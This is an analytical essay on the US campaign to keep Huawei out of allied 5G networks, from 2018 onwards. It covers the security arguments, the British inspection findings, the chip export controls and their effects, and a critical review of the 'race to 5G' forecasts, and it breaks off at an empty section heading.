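# The US campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment and its use as a model for AI competition with China

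## Why the United States objected to Huawei

From about 2018 to 2020 the United States government tried to keep Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, out of the fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks that American allies were about to build. American officials lobbied foreign governments, barred Huawei's equipment at home and restricted the company's supply of chips. They also warned at the time that China was winning a "race to 5G". Since 2025 American officials, companies and analysts have cited the episode as a lesson for competition with China in artificial intelligence (AI). The two cases are similar in that governments must now decide whose chips, data centres and models to build on, much as they once decided whose base stations to buy. The United States had several different fears about Huawei, and how far the similarity goes depends partly on what they were.

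### What a 5G network consists of

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the masts, antennas and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The core network identifies each user and routes traffic. Network operators buy most of this equipment from a handful of suppliers, chiefly Huawei and the smaller ZTE in China, Ericsson in Sweden, Nokia in Finland and Samsung in South Korea.

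5G came into commercial use in 2019. It offered faster connections, shorter delays and room for many more devices, and operators mostly built it on top of their existing fourth-generation (4G) networks. An operator with Huawei's 4G gear could therefore upgrade faster and more cheaply by staying with Huawei, as TIME's Charlie Campbell (2019) reported in *Inside the Controversial Company Helping China Control the Future of the Internet*.

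Military and intelligence officials worried most about the core because of its position in the network. Huawei's foreign business was mainly in other parts of the network. *Managing the Fifth Generation*, by the New York Times journalist David Sanger (2020), reports that most of the sixty 5G contracts the company had announced by October 2019 covered towers and radio components.

The supplier of a base station keeps writing its software for years after the sale. Some of the best evidence of what this involves comes from Britain, where the government-led HCSEC Oversight Board oversaw the inspection of Huawei's products. The board found in its *Annual Report 2020* that Britain's four operators were running five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019, and that Huawei's patches were large enough to change a significant part of the product. Many of Huawei's circuit boards in British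 networks also ran an old operating system whose maker was ending support. Huawei and the operators had to move each circuit board to new software or replace it, and by December 2019 they had dealt with 17% of them. A buyer who inspects the equipment on delivery therefore learns only a little about what will be running in the network three years later.

### How Huawei came to lead

Sanger estimates that Huawei held 28% of the world market for telecommunications equipment by mid-2018. No American company sold a complete 5G network. *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the fullest account of how this came about. It describes the decline of the American equipment makers alongside Huawei's rise over the same three decades.

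For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the US telephone system as a monopoly with the government's consent. It owned a manufacturer, Western Electric, and a research arm, Bell Labs. Guaranteed revenue from telephone customers let Bell Labs spend years on ideas that might fail, and the transistor was one result. In 1982, under antitrust pressure, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. These became its competitors as well as its equipment customers, so in the mid-1990s AT&T spun off the manufacturing business as Lucent, which could sell to them more easily.

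By 1999 Lucent was the largest equipment maker in the world, and Nortel, a Canadian firm with roots in Western Electric, was second. After the market fell, Lucent cut its research spending from an average of $5 billion in 1998–2000 to $1.2 billion in 2004–2006, and it had little new to sell when demand returned. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined firm in 2015. Nortel collapsed at the end of the 2000s.

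Other American technology companies had the money to enter the business but little reason to. In 2020 Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia earned profit margins of roughly 8, 6 and 3%, while the large American internet and software firms earned 21 to 42%. A new mobile generation takes about a decade to develop, but Silicon Valley laboratories typically gave a research project two or three years. American firms kept some valuable pieces, such as Cisco's switching equipment and Qualcomm's radio technology, and left the assembly of whole networks to others. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned of growing dependence on foreign suppliers and named Huawei as a threat, but Rubin and colleagues found no coordinated response from the White House. Officials at the time prioritized stable relations with China, and many disliked anything that looked like industrial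 policy.

Huawei grew up under opposite conditions. Ren Zhengfei, a former military engineer, founded it in 1987 to resell telephone switches, and the company established itself in rural areas of China before it expanded into Africa, Latin America and Russia. Rubin and colleagues single out three forms of state support:

- The government gave research subsidies, which mattered most in the early years, when Huawei had little revenue of its own.
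- State banks lent money to Huawei's foreign customers so that they could buy its equipment. An earlier study by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, counted 99 such loans worth about $14.8 billion.
- The state protected the home market, which made up around 40% of world demand for 4G equipment, and state-owned operators gave Huawei large contracts.

With this behind it Huawei could spend heavily on research and still charge, typically, 30% less than its rivals.

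The facts in this account are mostly sound, but it may put too much weight on Chinese subsidies. Direct research subsidies totaled about $1.2 billion over the five years before CSET wrote. Huawei had revenue of $107 billion in 2018 and, by Ren's account to Campbell, spent 14% of revenue on research, or about $15 billion a year. The subsidies were thus under 2% of the research budget. If state support was decisive in Huawei's later growth, it must have come through the home market and the loans. Rubin and colleagues say that indirect support had become the more important kind.

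The timing also fits poorly with the claim that Huawei drove American suppliers out of the market. ITT, once a leading American supplier in Europe, sold its equipment business in 1986, a year before Huawei was founded. Lucent's losses began in 2001, when Huawei was still a small competitor abroad. Ericsson and Nokia survived despite facing the same Chinese prices.

Other explanations therefore deserve considerable weight. Rubin and colleagues say the causes of the American decline are debated, and the possible causes they list include antitrust policy, shareholders' pressure for quick profits, and mismanagement, such as Nortel's unreliable accounts. They also cite the economist Rob Atkinson, who argues that Chinese state support reduces innovation overall. American prosecutors stress theft. Huawei admitted in 2003 that an employee had copied part of Cisco's router software, and it later settled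 claims by Motorola and T-Mobile. Ren denies that the company steals technology and points instead to its 80,000 research staff. These explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies, which matters because CSET was already presenting the case as a warning about AI in 2021.

### The security case

The danger that American officials saw in Huawei is better assessed as four separate claims, because the evidence for them differs a great deal. Officials usually presented them as a single danger.

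The most familiar objection was espionage. Huawei might build a "backdoor", a hidden means of access, into its equipment and let Chinese intelligence read the traffic. The public evidence for this is thin. Sanger reports that a US National Security Agency operation called Shotgiant, meant to uncover Huawei's secret connections, found little. Two incidents came up often. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that hackers had got into the African Union's headquarters through deliberate weaknesses in a computer system that Huawei had built. Huawei and China denied responsibility. In January 2019 Polish police arrested a Huawei employee on suspicion of spying, and Huawei dismissed the employee. Neither case involved a backdoor in a mobile operator's network, and Campbell noted in May 2019 that the United States had been unable to prove that one existed. Ren told Campbell that he would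 rather go to prison than install one.

A second fear was that China could shut down or degrade a network during a war or other crisis. Thomas Donahue, a former cyber official at the National Security Council, considered this a greater problem than espionage. No one could cite an example, and European governments called the case speculative. But the lack of past incidents is weaker evidence against sabotage than against spying, because a state would have good reason to save this capability for a crisis. The scenario is possible because the supplier stays involved after the equipment is installed. Sue Gordon, then the second-ranking US intelligence official, told Campbell that much of the danger lay in software such as routine security updates, which an operator can hardly refuse.

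Both claims assume that Huawei would cooperate, and American officials based that assumption on Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of June 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" (Article 7) and lets intelligence agencies demand that help (Article 14). In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, the China specialist Murray Scot Tanner (2017) pointed out that the law does not define "intelligence work" or give anyone an explicit right to refuse.

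Huawei relied on an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, which argued that the law does not mention backdoors or compel "malicious activities". Lester Ross of the law firm WilmerHale told the Financial Times that this argument was "disingenuous" because it left open how far Huawei had to cooperate. Wang Congwei, a partner at another Beijing firm, told the newspaper that Huawei could not refuse. Huawei also cited a review by the international firm Clifford Chance as independent legal advice, but Sinopsis, a research group on China, found in *Lawfare by proxy* that the review carried a disclaimer saying it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

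Huawei had the weaker argument in this exchange. Still, the law shows that the state may ask a company for help and that the company would struggle to refuse, not that the state ever asked Huawei to tamper with a foreign network. The wording of Article 7 also matters little. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told Campbell that Huawei would have little leeway to resist an instruction from the Communist Party, and that would presumably be true even without the law.

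The last of the four reasons, dependence, would apply even if Huawei did nothing wrong, so Ren's assurances do not answer it. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described how dependence might develop. As Chinese firms took a growing share of the market, their rivals would earn less and cut research, until buyers had few alternatives left. This reason also had the strongest evidence of the four, since Lucent and Nortel were already gone. But it is a reason to keep several suppliers in business, which does not by itself require an operator to avoid Huawei entirely.

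### What the British inspectors found

Britain had allowed Huawei into its networks and tried to manage the risk by inspection. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff held the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and an outside auditor checked its independence from Huawei headquarters every year. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired its Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

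In 2018 the centre examined 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* gives examples from the software of a 4G base station. One version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different releases, and each copy had to be updated separately. A later version had only six copies but still appeared to contain code open to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places Huawei's programmers had redefined the name of a safe memory-copying function so that it called an unsafe one, which made the code seem to follow Huawei's own security rules while breaking them.

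HCSEC inspected source code, the text that programmers write, but a base station runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a computer builds from that text. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the inspectors could not be confident that the two matched. By the end of 2019, they had confirmed a match for eight product builds, each as a special project.

The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. But in 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-line broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major fault. The board's *Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement during 2020.

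The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and it repeated this view in 2020. Huawei's defenders and critics could both use that finding, but it covers only the defects that the inspectors found. It cannot rule out a backdoor that they missed, especially in products where they could not match the code to the running software. The board also did not address legal pressure from Beijing, as the trade publication IT World Canada observed. Careless code is still dangerous whoever supplies it, because any capable attacker can exploit it, and a state that can use accidental flaws has less need to plant deliberate ones. HCSEC examined only Huawei's products, so its work cannot show whether Ericsson's or Nokia's were better.

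### Two aims

The campaign had two aims, network security and technological leadership, which officials often conflated. The United States wanted to keep equipment that China might exploit out of American and allied networks. It also wanted American companies, or at least Western ones, to dominate 5G and the industries that would grow up around it. The Defense Innovation Board was concerned with technological leadership when it warned that whichever country "owns 5G" would own many of the resulting innovations and set the standards for everyone else. President Trump added to the confusion in 2019 by calling Huawei a security issue in the spring and a trade issue in June.

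The two aims, security and leadership, call for different measures of success. Security depends on what equipment is in the networks and how well operators control it, while leadership depends on who sells the equipment and who profits from the services that run over it. If a German operator replaces Huawei's base stations with Ericsson's, that advances the security aim, but the United States still has no company that sells a 5G network. Conversely, American firms could make large profits from applications that run over Huawei's equipment.

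The aims can also conflict. When the United States restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, the company probably lost some support for the ageing operating system on its circuit boards in British networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board listed the restrictions among the reasons those networks remained exposed.

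## How the campaign worked and what it achieved

The United States could ban Huawei from its own networks, but abroad it had to persuade governments that often saw the risks differently. In 2019 and 2020 it also cut Huawei off from American technology. In Britain, at least, those restrictions did more to get Huawei removed than two years of trying to persuade the government.

### Restrictions at home

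The United States imposed its ban in stages. *Backfire* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists twelve measures between December 2017 and May 2025. The defence authorisation act of August 2018 barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and barred the use of federal grants, loans and subsidies to buy it. In May 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency over the telecommunications supply chain, in an executive order that let the Commerce Department block transactions with companies tied to "foreign adversaries".

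Huawei had little American business to lose. It put its US sales at only $1 billion when it gave up on the market, and most of its equipment there was in small rural networks. A March 2020 law set up a "rip and replace" programme to remove that equipment and reimburse the carriers. Congress first gave the programme $1.9 billion, but the carriers' costs came to about $5 billion. Congress did not cover the gap until December 2024, more than four years after the law passed. Many European operators depended on Huawei far more than the American carriers did.

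### Pressure on allies

At first, American diplomats relied on warnings. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States would be unable to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems. That May, officials from 32 countries met in Prague, and the Czech hosts published the Prague Proposals, a set of nonbinding principles that did not name Huawei. They advised governments to consider how much influence a foreign state had over a supplier, as well as the quality of the supplier's technology.

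In 2020 the State Department launched the Clean Network and asked governments and operators to commit to networks without Chinese suppliers. By January 2021 the department counted about 60 countries as members. A government could join by signing a declaration, without passing a law or setting a date for removing Chinese equipment, so the figure is a poor guide to what was in their networks.

In January 2020, Britain decided to let Huawei supply part of its 5G networks despite the American warning about intelligence sharing. Ministers told Parliament that the decision had no bearing on that sharing, citing GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which had "categorically confirmed" that the design of public networks had nothing to do with how Britain shared classified data. The American threat was also hard to believe, since carrying it out would have put at risk the intelligence that Britain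 supplied in return.

### How the chip rule worked

The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, citing the company's alleged business with Iran. American firms now needed a licence to sell to Huawei, and the department would normally refuse one. In principle this was a severe restriction, because ITIF counts 33 American companies among Huawei's 92 top suppliers.

An NCSC analysis from July 2020 explains why Huawei coped. The company had seen the listing coming and stockpiled components. In most cases, the controls covered a foreign-made product only if American parts and technology made up more than 25% of it, so Huawei could replace many American chips with designs from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon. The Commerce Department also issued temporary licences that let some trade continue.

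HiSilicon had no factory, so its most advanced chips came from Taiwan:

1. HiSilicon's engineers designed a processor in China, using American design software.
2. They sent the design to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made the chip on production lines that included American machines.
3. TSMC shipped the chip to Huawei. The American content was below the threshold, so TSMC needed no American licence.

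In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this route by amending the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad. Foreign manufacturers now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips it had helped to design if they made them with equipment derived from controlled American technology. This applied however little American content the chips contained. Advanced chip factories needed such equipment. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, although it could deliver chips already in production until mid-September.

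Huawei could still buy standard processors that other companies had designed. The NCSC warned in July that the United States could easily block this too, and in August the Commerce Department did so. It dropped the condition about design, so the rule covered any chip made with the relevant American technology if Huawei was the buyer or user.

This gave the United States a kind of influence that its diplomats had lacked. TSMC had reason to comply as long as it valued its American tools and customers more than Huawei's orders, even if it did not agree that Huawei was dangerous.

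### Britain's two decisions

Britain is the clearest example of how the chip rule affected an ally, because it made two decisions about Huawei within six months and published much of its reasoning. The January decision, which the UK Parliament published as *UK telecommunications* (2020), barred "high risk vendors" from safety-critical networks and from security-critical functions such as the core network. It also capped their share of the rest of the network at 35% and excluded them from sensitive sites. The NCSC already knew about the Entity List and had begun to examine the products Huawei had modified in response. It judged the risk manageable in the access network.

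The May chip rule changed that judgment. The NCSC expected the rule to disrupt Huawei's supplies within three to twelve months, but shortages were not the main problem. Huawei offered to set aside enough stock to meet two British operators' expected needs for five years. The NCSC was more worried about the equipment that would follow, and it saw two lawful ways for Huawei to keep producing under the sanctions:

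- Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' processors. The NCSC called it "fraught with risk" to fit new components into old designs, and years of inspections had given it little confidence in Huawei's engineering.
- Huawei could build a supply chain without American technology. The NCSC thought this would normally take decades. If Huawei managed it sooner, inspectors would have to assess unknown design tools and factory equipment as well as the finished product.

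The rule also threatened the inspections. The evaluation centre in Banbury was legally part of Huawei UK, which was on the Entity List. Huawei might therefore need an American licence to send its own products and code there.

On 14 July ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), attributed both steps to the sanctions. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise argued that managing the risk was still the right approach and that the circumstances had changed. Fortune (2020) reported that the government had "finally given in to pressure" from the United States and from Conservative MPs. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had voted against their own government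 over Huawei, cutting its majority to 24.

The NCSC's analysis supports the purchase ban much better than it supports the removal order. The centre objected to equipment that Huawei would redesign because of the rule, but it was willing to keep overseeing the 5G equipment already in place. It concluded that the dangers of removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks "far outweighed" those of keeping the equipment. The NCSC was considering a rapid replacement, while ministers allowed seven years for 5G alone, so its conclusion does not quite contradict the government's decision. Still, the NCSC gave no technical reason why sound older equipment had to be removed.

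The government also promised to make the removal "irreversible" in law. If American sanctions had been the only reason for it, the policy would be expected to end if they did. When a UK Parliament committee asked about this, the minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, replied that the policy could remain under review but that Washington was very unlikely to relent. The chip rule probably explains the timing of the reversal and the ban on purchases, while politics in Britain and Washington helps explain why ministers went further.

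Dowden estimated the total cost at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two to three years. He told the Commons in *UK Telecommunications* (2020) that the January restrictions accounted for up to £1 billion and a year of the delay. The purchase ban added up to £500 million and another year, and the removal order added hundreds of millions of pounds and a further delay. The figures rest partly on confidential talks with the operators, who had reason to stress the cost. BT, Vodafone and Three had all launched 5G with Huawei equipment, according to the IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September*.

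The decision also left Britain with two suppliers of mobile access equipment, Ericsson and Nokia. Dowden told the committee that losing another supplier would be the biggest immediate risk to diversity of supply. He hoped to attract Samsung or the Japanese company NEC, and eventually to use OpenRAN, a set of common interfaces that lets an operator combine parts from different makers. He expected that to take four or five years. The NCSC preferred to keep Huawei for a transitional period in fibre broadband, where it saw only one established alternative.

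Removing Huawei's equipment became a legal duty in October 2022. The direction to operators, which the UK government described in *Huawei legal notices issued*, set a deadline of December 2023 for the network core and kept the 2027 date for 5G. In late 2024 the minister Chris Bryant told the UK Parliament in a written answer, *Huawei* (2024), that only the deadlines at the end of 2025 and 2027 remained. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the operators have met the deadlines. When someone asked Ofcom, the regulator, in March 2026 whether the four big mobile companies had met each stage, it replied in *5G compliance* (2026) that it held no such record and that the technology ministry would.

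### Who else followed

Australia acted earlier and more firmly. In August 2018 it told operators not to rely on suppliers that a foreign government could direct outside the law, which ruled out Huawei and ZTE without naming them. Its signals intelligence agency argued that 5G would blur the line between the core and the edge of a network, so keeping Huawei out of the core would not be enough. Britain's January 2020 decision depended on that distinction. Australia's ban came nine months before the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, so the later American sanctions cannot explain it. Australian operators also had less to remove because they had not yet launched 5G.

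Germany took until July 2024 to reach an agreement with operators, under which they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages the access network by the end of 2029. Huawei's antennas and base-station hardware could stay. The agreement reduces the danger of remote control but leaves the operators dependent on Huawei for much of their equipment.

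The European Union found it harder to agree on a common policy, because national governments decide on their own security. In spring 2021 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), another Washington think tank, judged that most of Europe had either blocked Huawei or at least increased scrutiny of 5G bids, two very different outcomes. Two years later the European Commission found that only ten of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude risky suppliers. In January 2026 it proposed a law that would require their removal from mobile networks across the EU.

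By ITIF's count, twelve US allies had banned Huawei from 5G as of September 2025, and ten others had kept it out without a ban. Six were phasing it out, including Britain, France and Germany. Nine still had it in their networks: Hungary, Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines, South Korea, Spain, Thailand and Turkey. An alliance with the United States evidently helped the campaign but did not guarantee its success, since South Korea and the Philippines still had Huawei equipment despite depending on American military protection. The categories are coarse, because a country counts as a user even if only one of its operators has Huawei equipment.

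Outside US alliances, the campaign achieved much less. ITIF estimates that 3.2 billion people outside China live in countries where 5G networks rely on Huawei, though many of them will not use 5G themselves. For poorer countries, Huawei's low prices and China's loans mattered more than the risk of espionage.

China could also offer Covid-19 vaccines. According to CEPA, Brazil's communications minister asked Huawei executives for vaccines in February 2021, and two weeks later the government announced a 5G auction with Huawei as a major participant. President Bolsonaro had previously criticized China. The timing suggests a bargain but does not prove one. Brazilian operators already used a lot of Huawei equipment and had their own reasons to oppose a ban.

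### What the cut-off did to Huawei

Phones suffered most, because they needed the newest chips and, outside China, Google's software. ITIF's figures show a collapse followed by a partial recovery:

| Measure | Before the cut-off | Low point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of world smartphone shipments | 20% (2019) | close to zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Huawei's share of smartphone sales in China | 38% (2020) | about 5% (2021) | about 18% (April 2025) |
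| HiSilicon's share of the world market for smartphone chips | 16% (mid-2020) | zero (mid-2022) | 4% (early 2025) |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, from 891 billion to 637 billion yuan. By 2024 it had recovered to 862 billion yuan, or about $124 billion, still short of the peak. Part of the fall came from Huawei's 2020 sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to a group of private and state-backed investors for about $15 billion. Honor could then import foreign chips again. Together the two brands averaged 29% of the Chinese phone market from 2022 to 2024, so although the cut-off hurt Huawei's phone business, the damage was smaller than the table suggests.

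ITIF nevertheless argues that the export controls "backfired". Huawei remained the largest maker of telecommunications equipment, and says it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023. It developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which runs on more than a billion devices, and spent an average of 20% of its revenue on research between 2019 and 2023. ITIF estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024. *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, also credits the sanctions with strengthening China's chip industry, though Xu has an obvious interest in presenting them as a failure.

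The claim about lost sales is plausible, although the figure depends on assumptions about what Huawei would otherwise have bought. The claim that the controls made Huawei stronger is much weaker. Research spending rises as a share of revenue when revenue falls, and ITIF itself finds that Huawei's research budget grew more slowly after the restrictions. ITIF also shows that Huawei had been preparing since 2012 and had begun work on the foundations of HarmonyOS by about 2014, so the controls may have sped up these projects but did not start them. State money also mattered, and ITIF reports about $30 billion in support for chip plants after the listing.

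Two other figures in the same study suggest lasting damage. In 2018, HiSilicon and TSMC released a phone chip in the 7-nanometre class, then the most advanced. Huawei's comeback chip of 2023, which it had to have made in China, was still in the 7-nanometre class. Huawei also retreated from foreign markets, and China's share of its revenue rose from 59% in 2019 to 71% in 2024. ITIF says that foreign revenue fell by 7% between those years, but this fits the change in shares only if 7% is a yearly rate, which would mean Huawei lost about 30% of its foreign revenue in five years.

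The controls therefore did serious harm to Huawei without crippling it, and they gave both Huawei and the Chinese government a strong reason to replace American suppliers. Whether that outcome served US interests depends on what officials wanted. ITIF would have kept the campaign to exclude Huawei from allied networks but dropped the effort to cut the company off from its suppliers. Britain's experience counts against that proposal, because Britain excluded Huawei as a result of the supply restrictions.

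Since then Huawei has put much of its chip effort into AI. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China, and in 2025 Beijing began to discourage purchases of the weaker chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer, could still sell there. These moves created a much larger market for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, which it had announced in 2018, before the cut-off. By June 2026 Huawei and other Chinese firms were overtaking Nvidia in China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips.

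Huawei presented a faster computing cluster, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, in September 2026 and announced new Ascend chips for 2028 and 2029. But Chinese developers still often train their models on American chips, analysts told the Associated Press (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

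## Whether the 5G race turned out as predicted

The hope of American leadership depended on a race to build 5G, but the security case against Huawei did not, since a network can be insecure whoever builds it first. From 2017 onwards, officials, companies and consultants argued that countries that built 5G early would collect most of its economic gains. Much of this can now be checked, because 5G is in its eighth year of commercial use and has more than 3.4 billion subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Ericsson Flags Rising GenAI Traffic as 5G Subscriptions Surpass 3.4 Billion* (2026).

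### The claims

"The race to 5G is a race America must win," President Trump said on 12 April 2019, in remarks that the White House published. He said the wireless industry planned to invest $275 billion, which would create 3 million jobs and add $500 billion to the economy. The consulting firm Accenture had produced these estimates, which also appear in *The Global Race to 5G* (2018) by CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association.

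CTIA also commissioned the ranking behind many reports that China was ahead. Analysys Mason's *China holds narrow lead in global race to 5G* (2018) compared ten countries and put China first, followed by South Korea, the United States and Japan. It ranked them on readiness, based on how much radio spectrum governments had released, how easily operators could put up antennas, and what launch plans they had announced. At the time, CTIA was asking Washington for more spectrum and faster antenna approvals. *How Real Is the Race to 5G?* (Pressman, Fortune, 2018) pointed out that CTIA had an interest in a close race that the government could still help to win. The ranking may still have been fair, since the United States was short of the most useful spectrum.

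A year later officials said America was ahead. Trump predicted that 92 American markets would have 5G by the end of 2019, compared with 48 in South Korea. Counting markets favours a large country with many cities.

Deloitte's *5G*, published in August 2018, argued that an early network attracts users, whose data helps companies improve their services, which in turn attracts more users. Deloitte also cited Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its connections. It concluded that the first countries to adopt 5G could keep their advantage for more than a decade. China had built 350,000 new sites since 2015 and the United States fewer than 30,000, and Deloitte warned that it might become "near impossible to catch up".

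This argument is weakest where it moves from companies to countries, because the data goes to whoever runs the service. An American app can learn from users on a Korean network. Deloitte conceded that no one had tested whether Metcalfe's law applies to connected machines. Pressman doubted that the theory fitted the past, since Uber faced a Chinese rival in Didi even though the United States had led in the internet and 4G.

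The largest forecasts came from the research firm IHS Markit, working for Qualcomm, which designs 5G chips and licenses 5G patents. Qualcomm's *Landmark Study on Impact of 5G Mobile Technology Released* (2017) gives the two best-known forecasts for 2035, $12.3 trillion in goods and services and 22 million jobs. The job forecast covers only the work of building and supplying 5G itself, from which IHS Markit expected companies to earn a smaller sum, $3.5 trillion.

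An update by IHS Markit (2020) raised the totals to $13.1 trillion and 22.8 million jobs. The dollar figure includes sales between businesses as well as sales to final customers, so if 5G helps a mine, a steelworks and a carmaker, the same material can be counted three times. IHS Markit estimated a much smaller net gain to world GDP, $2.3 trillion in total through 2035.

The forecasts also never showed the United States taking most of the gains. Qualcomm's original version listed 9.5 million of the jobs in China and 3.4 million in the United States. In 2020 IHS Markit raised China's expected output further, largely because China was investing more. Spending more on networks raises a country's expected output in these forecasts whether or not anyone profits from the networks.

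### How Recon Analytics valued 4G leadership

CTIA needed evidence that winning pays, and it commissioned a study of 4G from Recon Analytics, a telecommunications research firm. Recon concluded that American leadership had added nearly $100 billion to annual GDP by 2016. The Free State Foundation's *U.S. Leadership Must Continue in 5G Wireless Deployment* (2018) summarises the result, and Recon Analytics' *The 4G Decade* (2020) extends the same calculation to 2019. It has four steps:

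1. Recon put the contribution of the wireless industry, and of the companies that depend on it, at $195.5 billion in 2011.
2. It projected this forward on the trend of the 3G years, which gave $350.3 billion for 2016.
3. It estimated that the actual contribution in 2016 was $445 billion.
4. It credited the difference of about $95 billion to 4G leadership.

The result depends heavily on the second step. Recon's projections for 2014, 2016 and 2019 lie almost exactly on a straight line that rises by about $31 billion a year, which means growth of 16% in the first year and a smaller percentage in each later year. If Recon had assumed a steady 16% instead, its projection for 2016 would have been about $408 billion and the gain only $37 billion, less than half as large. Neither assumption is obviously right.

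The other inputs are uncertain too. *The Wireless Industry*, an earlier study by Recon's founder, Roger Entner, described the $195.5 billion as worldwide economic activity, of which $146.2 billion stayed in the United States. Accenture's *U.S. Wireless Industry Contributes $475 Billion Annually to America's Economy* (2018), also commissioned by CTIA, gives a figure for 2016 that is $30 billion higher than Recon's, a difference equal to almost a third of the gain Recon claimed to find.

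Even if Recon's figure were precise, it would show only that the industry grew faster than before. The modern smartphone arrived in 2007, three years before 4G reached American customers, and would have increased spending on apps and mobile advertising on any reasonably fast network. 4G no doubt added to this, but countries that launched it later also got video streaming and ride-hailing. Recon's method cannot separate the benefit of having 4G from the benefit of having it first.

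Measuring the benefit of launching 4G early would require an estimate of what the United States would have earned if it had launched a year or two later. A study could compare countries with different launch dates, adjust for income, smartphone use and the strength of their existing software companies, and check whether the early countries pulled ahead only after launch. CTIA offered a rougher comparison, pointing out that Europe and Japan lost most of their phone makers after they lost the lead in networks. The arrival of the iPhone and Android fits the timing of those losses just as well.

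Accounts even disagree about whether America was first. CTIA wrote that America "won the race to 4G" in 2010, after Europe had led in 2G and Japan in 3G. In *America Will Win the Global Race to 5G*, Michael Kratsios, then the deputy US chief technology officer, wrote that America had consistently led the deployment of new generations. Tom Wheeler disagreed with both in a 2019 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, from 2013 to 2017, wrote that the United States had not been first with any generation.

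### Deployment and speed

In *Who's going to win the 5G 'race'?*, Simon Pike, commenting on an article by Marti, compared 5G to a triathlon. The first stage was the flurry of announcements, the second building the networks, and the third earning a return. He said the leader after the first stage often does not win.

China has clearly built more 5G base stations than the United States. In about 2023, KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, counted 206 per 100,000 people in China, 77 in the United States and 419 in South Korea. But base stations are a means of providing coverage, and coverage was better in the United States. KPMG reported that 54% of people with 5G phones there had access to a 5G network most of the time, against 35% in South Korea, 27% in China and 17 to 19% in the European countries it compared.

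Much of this is due to the frequencies that operators use. Low-frequency signals travel for miles but carry less data than high-frequency signals, which fade over short distances and are blocked by walls and trees. Most countries chose mid-band frequencies for 5G as a compromise. American operators could cover large areas cheaply with low-band signals, but Analysys Mason expected the United States to rank only sixth of ten countries in mid-band spectrum by the end of 2018.

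Washington had made much more high-band spectrum available. Wheeler quotes an anonymous White House official who complained in 2019 that America was winning a race "that no one else is running". South Korea's experience suggests the official had a point. Its government cancelled the operators' high-band licences in 2023 because they had failed to build the networks.

The United States has since caught up. Ericsson reports that 5G, including mid-band, now reaches 90 to 95% of people in North America, mainland China and India. India was not among the ten countries in the 2018 ranking. At the end of 2025, 5G accounted for 79% of mobile subscriptions in North America, 60% in North East Asia and 54% in Western Europe, according to Ericsson (2026). The North East Asian figure also covers countries such as Japan and South Korea, so it is only a rough guide to China. Still, Deloitte's warning that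 latecomers might be unable to catch up was wrong about coverage. Europe has lagged on most of these measures.

Neither the United States nor China made KPMG's top ten countries for speed. South Korea came first, with a median download speed of about 420 megabits per second, and France came tenth at 107. Gaps this wide suggest that KPMG may have mixed different kinds of measurement, so the ranking is approximate. Trump had said that 5G would be as much as 100 times faster than 4G. Even South Korea's speed was only about ten times the average American 4G speed in 2019, which Recon puts at 41 megabits per second.

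The theory behind the race was that early deployment would be enough to create dominant new companies. South Korea is a useful test because it was among the first countries to launch 5G and led on base stations and speed. It has good networks, but it has not produced a 5G service that the rest of the world depends on.

### Equipment and patents

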